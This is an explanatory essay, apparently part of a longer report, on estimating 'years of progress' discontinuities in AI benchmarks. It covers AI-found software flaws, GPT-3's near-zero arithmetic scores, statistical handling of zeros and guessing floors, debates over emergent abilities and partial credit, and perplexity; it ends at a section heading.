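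The number of registered flaws can rise for administrative reasons. The Linux project began registering its own flaws in February 2024, then added thousands of entries for fixes to older versions of its software. Entries are also dated by when they were published, not when the flaws were discovered. People were already using Mythos Preview to find flaws before it was announced, which may have raised March's figure. By late May, Anthropic was reporting more than ten thousand serious finds, some of which were not yet public.

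To isolate the middle term, researchers would need to have old and new models search the same code with the same budget. In June, Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering source code flaws where leading models still scored well below the maximum. Such tests are hard to build because nobody knows all the flaws in a real program, so a score based on the known ones gives no credit for finding others. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark from September, tests the related skill of working out what input will make a program reach a chosen part of its code.

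There is good evidence that earlier models could already find software flaws. The security company Intel 471 says Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found and confirmed more than 500 in open-source software. This is Anthropic's own figure, but it concerns the same kind of search by an older model. Another company, AISLE, says some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

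The evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is ambiguous. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would have. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

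Mythos Preview may still have been better. Amazon's cloud division said that it improved on earlier models, and Epoch AI concluded that it was better at judging how serious a flaw is and raised fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery, but that finding concerns AI in general and is weak evidence about which model made the difference.

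*SoK* (2026), a November survey of the field, states that AI agents "have been shown" to discover and confirm flaws without human help. That wording is right because a demonstration establishes only the latest date at which an ability could have first appeared. The Opus 4.6 result puts that date at least two months before Mythos Preview's announcement, and testing older models with the same code and budget might move it back further. The surge instead shows when many organisations began paying for large-scale searches.

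## What the calculation does when earlier scores are near zero

If older models scored zero or close to it on a test, the years-of-progress calculation has earlier scores to use, but the result is still usually worthless, mostly for arithmetical reasons. GPT-3's results on sums are an example of such scores.

### GPT-3's arithmetic scores

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. Eight covered addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. One covered two-digit multiplication, and one combined three single digits, as in 6 + (4 × 8). Each problem was a question in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and in the few-shot version it followed 50 solved examples. Scoring was by exact match, so an answer with one wrong digit earned nothing. Researchers disagree about whether partial credit would remove the jump.

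Seven smaller versions of GPT-3 took the same tests. The table gives the few-shot scores on four of them, in per cent.

| Weights, billions | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Three-digit subtraction | Five-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 |
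| 6.7 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 13 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 175 | 100 | 80.2 | 94.2 | 9.9 |

On a test of 2,000 problems, each right answer adds 0.05 percentage points to the score, so many of these scores reflect only a few right answers. The smallest model got three of the three-digit additions right and one of the subtractions. The 0.35-billion-parameter model got nine additions right, and the next larger model, twice its size, got six.

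The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for the three-digit problems to see whether it had memorised the answers. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain its scores. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. However, 17 memorised answers could explain nearly all of the 18 additions that the 6.7-billion-parameter model got right, so a score this low may not reflect any ability to add.

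At the bottom of the table, scores rise steeply with model size. OpenAI reported all eight models in the same paper, so the table doesn't show a change over time, and treating the small models as substitutes for older ones would need a separate argument. OpenAI also wrote the problems itself, so no earlier model had a score on them.

### Dividing by zero

Suppose the best models of 2018 and 2019 had both scored zero on the five-digit subtraction test. The past rate would then be zero points a year, and the formula would divide GPT-3's 9.9 points by zero.

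The calculation would give an infinite discontinuity whether GPT-3 had got one problem right or all 2,000, so the result does not measure the size of the advance.

An exponential trend does no better, because it multiplies the score by the same factor every year, and zero times any factor is still zero. A score of zero also can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm.

Under AI Impacts' rules, two scores of zero are enough for a trend. The group would probably have treated that flat trend as linear, so the calculation would still divide by zero.

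### Two right answers, then four, then 800

Scores slightly above zero do give finite answers. In an invented example, the best model of one year gets 2 problems right on a 2,000-problem test. A year later the best model gets 4, and a year after that a new model gets 800, or 40%. The two standard trends give:

linear: (800 − 4) ÷ 2 − 1 = 397 years

exponential: ln(800 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2) − 1 ≈ 6.6 years

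By AI Impacts' thresholds, the first answer is a large discontinuity and the second is too small to count as substantial. Two earlier scores fit either shape exactly, and the group prefers exponentials in doubtful cases, so it would probably have chosen the second answer.

Neither shape suits a score that stops at 100%. An exponential that doubles every year from 0.2% passes 100% after nine years and keeps going. A better choice for such scores is the log-odds. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

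log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Scores of 10% and 1% have log-odds of about −2.2 and −4.6, and scores of 90% and 99% have log-odds of about 2.2 and 4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight trend in log-odds can continue indefinitely while the score stays between 0 and 100%. The same trend plotted as ordinary scores is an S-shaped curve.

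There is also a reason from the theory of testing. When Epoch AI compared possible trend lines in April 2026, it built its mathematics index on a model in which the log-odds of answering a question correctly are:

a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the log-odds of a correct answer to each question rise steadily too. This holds exactly for a whole test only when its questions are alike. Three-digit subtraction questions are fairly similar, but on a test that mixes easy and very hard questions, the overall score climbs more gradually than the score on any single question.

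In the example, the three scores have log-odds of −6.91, −6.21 and −0.41. The past rate is 0.69 a year, so the new gain of 5.81 equals 8.4 years of progress at that rate. One year passed, so the discontinuity is 7.4 years.

This is close to the exponential answer because the two scales are nearly the same for low scores. When p is tiny, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the log-odds are nearly the logarithm of the score. Using log-odds therefore solves the problem at the ceiling but does not help with the one at zero.

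### How much one right answer matters

The first score is the weakness in all three results. The next table varies it and keeps the other two at 4 and 800.

| Right answers in the first year | Linear, years | Exponential, years | Log-odds, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 264 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 397 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 795 | 17 | 19 |
| 4 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

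If the oldest model had got 3 answers right instead of 2, the exponential result would have risen by nearly eleven years to about 17 years, crossing the ten-year threshold. If the new model had got 1,000 right instead of 800, the result would have risen by only about four months. The size of the jump depends far more on the score of the oldest and worst model than on the new model's score.

The oldest model's score also depends largely on luck. On fresh sets of 2,000 problems, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would get 2 right on average, but it would get exactly 2 on only 27% of the sets. It would get 1 on another 27%, 3 on 18% and none on 14%.

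The second score also varies. Even if the true rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the later model would score no higher than the earlier one in more than a quarter of such comparisons, and the measured rate of progress would be zero or negative.

A common way to handle zeros is to add 1 to every score before taking logarithms. Economists often do this with earnings, because some people earn nothing. Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that this makes the average effect of a treatment, such as job training, depend on the units. If the treatment changes how many people are at zero, a researcher can make the effect any size by changing the units, for example from dollars to cents. They also reran published studies that used a closely related method. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

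The same fault affects the years-of-progress calculation. Take scores of 0, 4 and 800 right answers, add 1 to each, and fit an exponential:

| How the scores are written | Values before adding 1 | Discontinuity, years |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0, 4, 800 | 2.2 |
| Per cent | 0, 0.2, 40 | 18 |
| Fractions | 0, 0.002, 0.4 | 166 |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. Chen and Roth trace the problem to the change from zero to a nonzero value, which has no percentage size, so any method that produces one relies on an assumed value. If two earlier scores are both zero, the calculation still doesn't produce a number after adding 1 to each, because the scores remain equal.

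### When the floor is a guess

A model can score above zero on a multiple-choice test by guessing. GPT-3's testers gave it 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question had five options, so random guessing gets 20% right on average. GPT-3 scored 65.2%, its smallest version scored 30.5%, and college applicants had averaged 57%.

The standard correction moves the guessing score to zero:

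corrected score = (score − guessing) ÷ (maximum − guessing)

Epoch AI used this formula on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and replaced any negative result with zero. The formula includes a maximum because even the best possible answer scores less than 100% on some of these tasks. With a maximum of 100%, the formula changes GPT-3's score on the analogies from 65.2% to 56.5% and the small model's from 30.5% to 13.1%. This raises the ratio between the two scores from about two to more than four.

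How much the correction changes the size of a jump depends on whether the trend is linear or exponential. Suppose a test has four options per question, and yearly records go from 26% to 27% and then to 60%. With a linear trend, the jump is 32 years with or without the correction, because subtracting and dividing by fixed numbers changes the gain and the past rate in the same proportion. With an exponential trend, the correction shrinks the jump from 20 years to about 3, because the earlier rise from 26% to 27% is growth of only 4% on the raw scores but a doubling on the corrected ones.

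The correction shows how close the earlier scores were to chance, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Luck affects these scores more than it would on a test where guessing earns zero. On 2,000 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will usually get between 462 and 538 right, so a score of 26%, or 520 right, is within the range expected from guessing.

ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33%. On its hardest round, the seven smaller GPT-3 models scored between 32.7% and 36.0% few-shot. The model with 1.3 billion weights scored highest of the seven, and the next larger one, with 2.7 billion, scored lowest. The full GPT-3 scored 40.2%. Corrected for guessing, its score is about 10%, while the smaller models' scores are 0 to 4% and were probably mostly noise.

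A test can have two floors. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so each question has two possible answers. Brown and colleagues report a zero-shot score of exactly 0% for all eight models, and scores of 49 to 50% for all eight when the prompt contained one solved example. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the zeros almost certainly reflect how the researchers posed or marked the questions. The apparent gain of 50 points is a move from one floor to the other, and both scores are zero after the guessing correction.

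### What a score of zero establishes

A zero still contains information, and the amount depends on how many times the model tried. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported that a new operation had caused no deaths. If none of 100 patients died, the operation's true death rate could still be as high as about 3%.

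The 13-billion-parameter model scored zero on five-digit subtraction, so the upper limit on its accuracy is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. GPT-3's 9.9% was therefore at least sixty times as high. This comparison gives a minimum size for the gap without needing a trend.

The rule of three is meant for more than 30 attempts. For ten attempts that all fail, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The models that failed all ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack could therefore have had true success rates of up to about one in four. This limit applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the testers used.

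Researchers usually calculate error bars from the standard error, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is zero when the score is zero, however few questions the test had. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that a zero-width error bar wrongly suggests certainty, and that for scores slightly above zero the bars can extend below 0%. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores and found that, at 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

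Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the usual 95% interval on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but it also fails on a test of 2,000 questions when only two answers are right. It runs from −0.04% to 0.24%, and a score can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of two methods they recommend, runs from 0.03% to 0.36%. For the second year's four right answers, it runs from 0.08% to 0.51%. The two Wilson intervals overlap so much that there may have been no progress between the first year and the second.

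### What can still be reported

For the example with 2, 4 and 800 right answers, a researcher can report a range. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the first two success rates runs from about 0.3 to 22. If the true rate had been growing 22-fold a year, the new model would be only about 0.7 years early, assuming the score of 4 reflects the true success rate. The interval also includes no growth, in which case the discontinuity would have no upper limit. If the trend was exponential, the data support a claim of "at least eight months", which is much weaker than "6.6 years".

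A lower bound can also come from data outside the test. When AI Impacts assessed the *Great Eastern*, it had no long record of ship sizes overall, but it had one for the Royal Navy, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. The largest ship overall could never have been smaller than the navy's largest. Because the two had recently been equal, the overall maximum could not have been growing faster than the navy's. The *Great Eastern* was well ahead of the navy's trend, so AI Impacts could call it a very likely discontinuity without knowing the overall trend.

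A similar argument seems possible with two scores of zero. Suppose that two models released a year apart each solved none of 2,000 problems, and that a third model solved 40% of them a year later. By the 3/n rule, the second model's true rate was below 0.15%, so a straight line through the first two models' true rates rises by at most 0.15 percentage points a year. At that rate, the third model's score came at least 265 years early.

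But the bound depends entirely on the straight line. The true rate might have been one in a million in the first year and one in a thousand in the second, and both models would quite possibly have scored zero. If that thousandfold yearly increase had continued, the new model would have reached its score about seven weeks later than the trend predicts. The zeros only put an upper limit on the earlier true rates, so they don't establish a rate of progress as the navy's ships did.

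If both earlier scores are zero, the right entry is "cannot be computed", unless there is independent evidence for the shape of the trend. The entry is more useful if it also gives the number of attempts the old models had, the highest success rate consistent with their failures, and the new score. Chen and Roth similarly suggest that economists estimate the move away from zero separately from growth among people already above it. For a benchmark, this means giving the date of the first score clearly above the floor and calculating rates of progress only from later scores.

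The calculation can work with low earlier scores if they are based on enough right answers. If the first two models had got 40 and 80 problems right instead of 2 and 4, the exponential answer would be 2.3 years, and one more right answer from the first model would change it only to 2.4. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would need 40,000 problems to get about 40 right. A computer can generate that many arithmetic problems in a moment, but FrontierMath has only about 300 problems, and more than 60 mathematicians helped develop it.

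## Whether finer scoring brings the missing trend back

Keeping the same questions but giving partial credit for mostly correct answers is another way to learn about weak models, and it takes less work than writing thousands more problems. If weak models turn out to have been improving steadily under such a score, the calculation can again use a past rate. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many jumps would remain after this change, mostly by comparing models of different sizes.

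### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Plotted against model size, scores for such an ability stay near chance up to some size and then rise well above chance. Extending a line through the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

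The examples come from several developers. On a mixed arithmetic test, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the 13-billion-weight version was the first to do clearly better, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics, three families of models did no better than chance at about 10 billion weights or fewer, but much better at 70 to 280 billion.

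The third example is WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 scored at chance. Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion weights, even though it also processes text only from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had suspected was the reason for GPT-3's score. Wei and colleagues didn't treat the size at which models first beat chance as fixed, since better training data might lower it.

These jumps can happen while overall progress stays very regular. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's average loss on broad text falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add weights, data and computing power. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. One task is a tiny part of all text, so a model can go from failing at it to succeeding with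 hardly any effect on the average. For instance, Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but then a doubling from 68 to 138 billion weights raised the share of their programs that solved the problem from 6% to 13%.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Their argument starts from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow:

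loss per token = (N ÷ c)^α

Here N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, the chance p of getting one token right also changes smoothly:

p = e^(−loss per token)

Exact-match scoring gives credit for an answer of L tokens only if all L are right. If errors are independent of one another, the chance of that is:

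exact-match score ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead count how many tokens are wrong:

wrong tokens per answer ≈ L × (1 − p)

The second score is linear in p, and the first is a steep curve. For ten-token answers, they compare as follows.

| Chance of getting one token right | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

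The step from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while the step from 0.8 to 0.95 removes one and a half errors but adds 49 points.

Exact-match scoring can create a discontinuity even when per-token accuracy rises steadily. Suppose the best models of three successive years get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Their exact-match scores on a ten-token answer are 0.1%, 1.3% and 10.7%. A linear trend through the first two scores would reach 10.7% 6.5 years later than the third model did.

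An exponential trend doesn't have this problem, because the length of the answer cancels out:

ln(p₃^L ÷ p₂^L) ÷ ln(p₂^L ÷ p₁^L) = ln(p₃ ÷ p₂) ÷ ln(p₂ ÷ p₁)

On an exponential trend, the third of the same three models is about two months behind, whether the answers have one token or ten. So if the true exact-match rates were known, partial credit would not help a researcher who uses an exponential trend.

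Partial credit helps because in practice the rates are not known and have to be estimated. On a test of 2,000 problems with ten-token answers, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 would solve about two problems, far too few to support a trend. But it would also produce 20,000 tokens, about half of them right. If errors are independent, that is enough to estimate the per-token probability to within about 0.7 percentage points.

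### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four publicly available versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero and then jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. These scores improved gradually with size.

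Another test kept exact-match scoring but used many more problems. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L predicts. The small models had appeared to score zero because the earlier test had too few problems to detect their rare successes.

For other developers' models, the researchers used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules there showed any sign of emergence. Two rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and no credit otherwise.

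The 92% is suggestive, but its strength as evidence depends on how common the two rules are across BIG-Bench. If most tasks use them, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. A few apparent jumps will also be luck, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One family of small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability appeared suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular one. The researchers wrote that they did not claim language models cannot have emergent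 abilities.

### Jumps that remain

OpenAI's original GPT-3 results allow a rough check, because they include a 13-billion-weight model missing from the four-model experiment. If every three-digit addition problem had a three-digit answer, and a model got each digit right or wrong independently, the cube root of its score would be its chance of getting each digit right. That chance comes to 21%, 44% and 93% for the versions with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion weights. For the smallest version it is 11%, about the same as guessing.

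The estimated digit score rose by 10 points while size grew 54-fold, then by 23 points when size doubled. Finer scoring makes the jump much smaller but leaves a clear bend. The estimate is crude, since some answers have four digits and GPT-3 often processes several digits as one token, but assuming four digits instead of three gives the same pattern. The rescoring experiment could easily have missed the bend, because it used only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

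Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and the p^L correction doesn't apply. Wei and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2022. They accepted that exact match could hide gradual gains, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the ordinary scores were near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best a partial explanation, since several of their examples were classification tasks.

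Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the wrong options too. A model can raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30% and still get no credit if it gives a wrong one 35%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve tests and found that each step in turning the probability of the right answer into the final score weakened the relation to scale.

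The obvious remedy is to score the probabilities themselves. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 30 models of 0.3 to 32 billion weights, trained from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's loss on its training text with its scores on twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese), models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose gradually.

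Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability given to the right option. This probability stayed flat at chance until the same loss as before, then began to rise. They also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

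The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this didn't mean that the models had become better at identifying the right answers. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75 whichever answer is right. One that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly. Du and colleagues found that no model beat 0.75 until its loss reached the threshold. A smooth curve under a finer score may show progress in something other than the ability in question.

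The reported scores bend and then climb, which is less dramatic than a leap. This still doesn't help with the years-of-progress calculation. Even under partial credit, scores on these two exams stayed flat at chance before the bend, so the past rate of progress is zero.

### One training run per size

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, it trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

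At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so exact match did not create the split. They found the same in 80 runs of a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers and retraining it on news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. That split mainly separates runs that learned to answer in the required format from runs that didn't,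 so it is weak evidence about knowledge of law or mathematics.

Luck of this kind affects a record of the best score at each date. If five developers each train a model that has a 10% chance of acquiring some ability, there is a 41% chance that at least one model acquires it. The record then jumps, although the typical model still fails.

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used saved copies of Pythia, a set of small research models with 14 to 410 million weights and ten runs at each size. One task was to continue a string of digits that had begun to repeat. Only the next token was scored, so small gains could not compound over a long answer. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the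 next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights, but some runs of smaller models never did.

The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. They took the patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it, which recovered most of the gain. This is the best evidence that some jumps reflect a change inside the model, though the models are tiny and the tasks very simple. Some earlier progress may also be invisible, because the graphs plot probability, and a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on them.

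*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Few cases have had a test as direct as the one on Pythia. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour calling an ability emergent only if researchers can find an internal mechanism that explains it. They write that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested by that standard.

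### Forecasting a steep rise

A steep rise in scores can still be predictable. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on common benchmarks and found that three summary numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. They then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task rise linearly with these numbers, which gives an S-shaped curve for the score itself.

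The researchers tried this on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with the least computing power and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, they had to fit it to an even weaker group, because many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores. The predictions were accurate, often including the point at which scores began to rise sharply, and were much better than predictions from computing power alone. The researchers published their curves in May 2024, and 20 models released after that also fitted them.

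These tasks kept their ordinary all-or-nothing scores. The apparent break disappeared because there were dozens of models, where earlier graphs had about five, and a better measure of how strong each one was. Ruan and colleagues' method needs some models that score slightly above chance, which largely reconciles their result with Du and colleagues'. Researchers may be able to forecast how scores will improve once the first weak signs of an ability appear, but they can't tell from the scores when improvement will start while every model still scores at chance.

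### A nearly right sum is still wrong

Partial credit may recover a smooth trend in something nobody wants, such as sums with most of their digits right. If a model is asked for 48 + 76, which is 124, the answers 123 and 924 would each earn credit for two correct digits, but neither helps someone who needs the exact total of a bill.

Finer scoring can also reward a model that lacks the ability altogether. For example, a program could add each column of two four-digit numbers correctly but never carry a one. Over all pairs from 0000 to 9999, with answers written as five digits, it would get about 61% of the digits right and 9% of the sums. Someone who saw only the digit score could conclude that the program was well on its way to learning addition, even though it had not learned to carry, which is the hard part.

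When p is already high, partial credit makes important gains look small. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.95 to 0.999 adds only 5 points to the token score, but it raises the share of fully correct answers from 60% to 99%. That increase may determine whether people can rely on the model.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. Developers often discover a new ability by releasing a model and seeing what people use it for, and people use it for tasks it can complete. Researchers may find a smoother score only after they have seen the jump and gone looking for one. The report also notes that some tasks have no obvious smooth score. A computer program passes its tests or fails them, and two programs that pass may share almost no lines, so counting the tokens that match a reference answer would mean little.

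This objection can be answered for some tasks. If p improves predictably and the p^L rule holds, a researcher can use p to forecast the score that people care about. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's larger tests suggest that this works roughly for arithmetic. Partial credit is also the more natural score for work such as translation, where a text with one wrong word in fifty is still mostly useful. For a new ability, however, the researcher has to choose the smooth score before seeing the jump. Otherwise they could pick whichever score gives a smooth trend, just as someone could fit a hyperbola to warship sizes after the fact.

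### Smooth in size, abrupt in time

Nearly all of this evidence shows how ability changes with model size, loss or general strength, but calculating years of progress requires data on how ability changes over time. Ability can change smoothly with one of those measures but abruptly over time, or the reverse.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3, released 15 months later, had about 117 times as many. If a score rose by exactly 10 points with every tenfold increase in size, GPT-3 would beat GPT-2 by about 21 points. If the largest models had been growing tenfold every three years, that gain would normally take 6.2 years, so GPT-3 would be nearly five years ahead of the trend. With tenfold growth every seven months, GPT-3 would be on trend.

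The history of the GPT series fits the faster rate. The first GPT, from June 2018, had about 0.12 billion weights, and GPT-2 was about 13 times as large eight months later. GPT-3 continued at almost exactly that pace. The answer changes if other developers are included, because the largest earlier model of this kind was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion weights. Size grew 11-fold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, then tenfold in the three and a half months or so from Turing-NLG to GPT-3. At the GPT-2 to Turing-NLG rate, GPT-3 reached its size about eight months early, and any ability that rose in step with the logarithm of size would have been early by the same amount.

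An ability that rises abruptly with model size can still improve gradually over time if developers release many models near the size where the jump occurs or find better ways to train smaller ones. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less computing power because it had more and better training text. The size needed for an ability therefore changes over the years, which a graph of ability against model size doesn't show.

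GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show how much a finer score could help if dates were available. For illustration, the smallest version of GPT-3 stands in here for the first GPT, and the version with 1.3 billion weights stands in for GPT-2. The two versions got 3 and 11 of the 2,000 sums right. The per-digit scores are again the cube roots of the share of sums answered correctly.

| Score | GPT-3 ahead of a linear trend | GPT-3 ahead of an exponential trend |
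|---|---|---|
| Whole sums right | 134 years | 1.3 years |
| Digits right, estimated | 7 years | 1.3 years |

Finer scoring reduces the linear estimate by more than a century but does not change the exponential estimate, because the length of the answer cancels out. Even the smaller figure is unstable, since it would be 3 years if the smallest version had got five sums right instead of three. All four figures also depend on the assumption that the models of 2018 and 2019 would have scored like small models from 2020, which partial credit cannot establish.

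## Using text-prediction error as a stand-in for the missing trend

Nobody recorded how the models of 2018 and 2019 did on the arithmetic problems used to test GPT-3, so there are no earlier scores for partial credit to refine. Researchers did record how well those models predicted text. If a model's other abilities develop from its ability to predict text, those records might supply the missing trend.

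### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is the average loss in another form:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Suppose a model gave the three words of a short text probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 2.30, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10. The model did as well as if it had narrowed each word down to ten equally likely options. If it had given the last word 16% instead of 2%, its perplexity would have been 5.

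A model's perplexity can halve while its top guess for the last word stays wrong, in which case exact-match scoring would show no progress. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000, and almost anything it learns will lower that number, so weak models get informative scores instead of zeros. Perplexity also has a lower limit, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so progress must eventually slow.

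Language models also have a long record of perplexity scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. The best scores improved fairly smoothly from at least 2014 and kept roughly the same pace in 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers appeared. The transformer is the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

Scores can be compared only on the same text. GPT-2's perplexity was 35.8 on the Penn Treebank and 42.2 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, according to a LessWrong discussion, *where is human level on text prediction gpts task*. The prompt also affects scores. On the final words of LAMBADA's passages, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0 with no examples in the prompt and 1.9 with several, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2.

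The size of a jump in perplexity, as in other measures, depends on the shape of the trend it is compared with. Suppose the best perplexity in three successive years was 60, 50 and 35. If the first two scores set a linear trend, the third came half a year early. If they set an exponential trend, it came about a year early. An exponential trend in perplexity is a linear trend in loss, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

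### GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank

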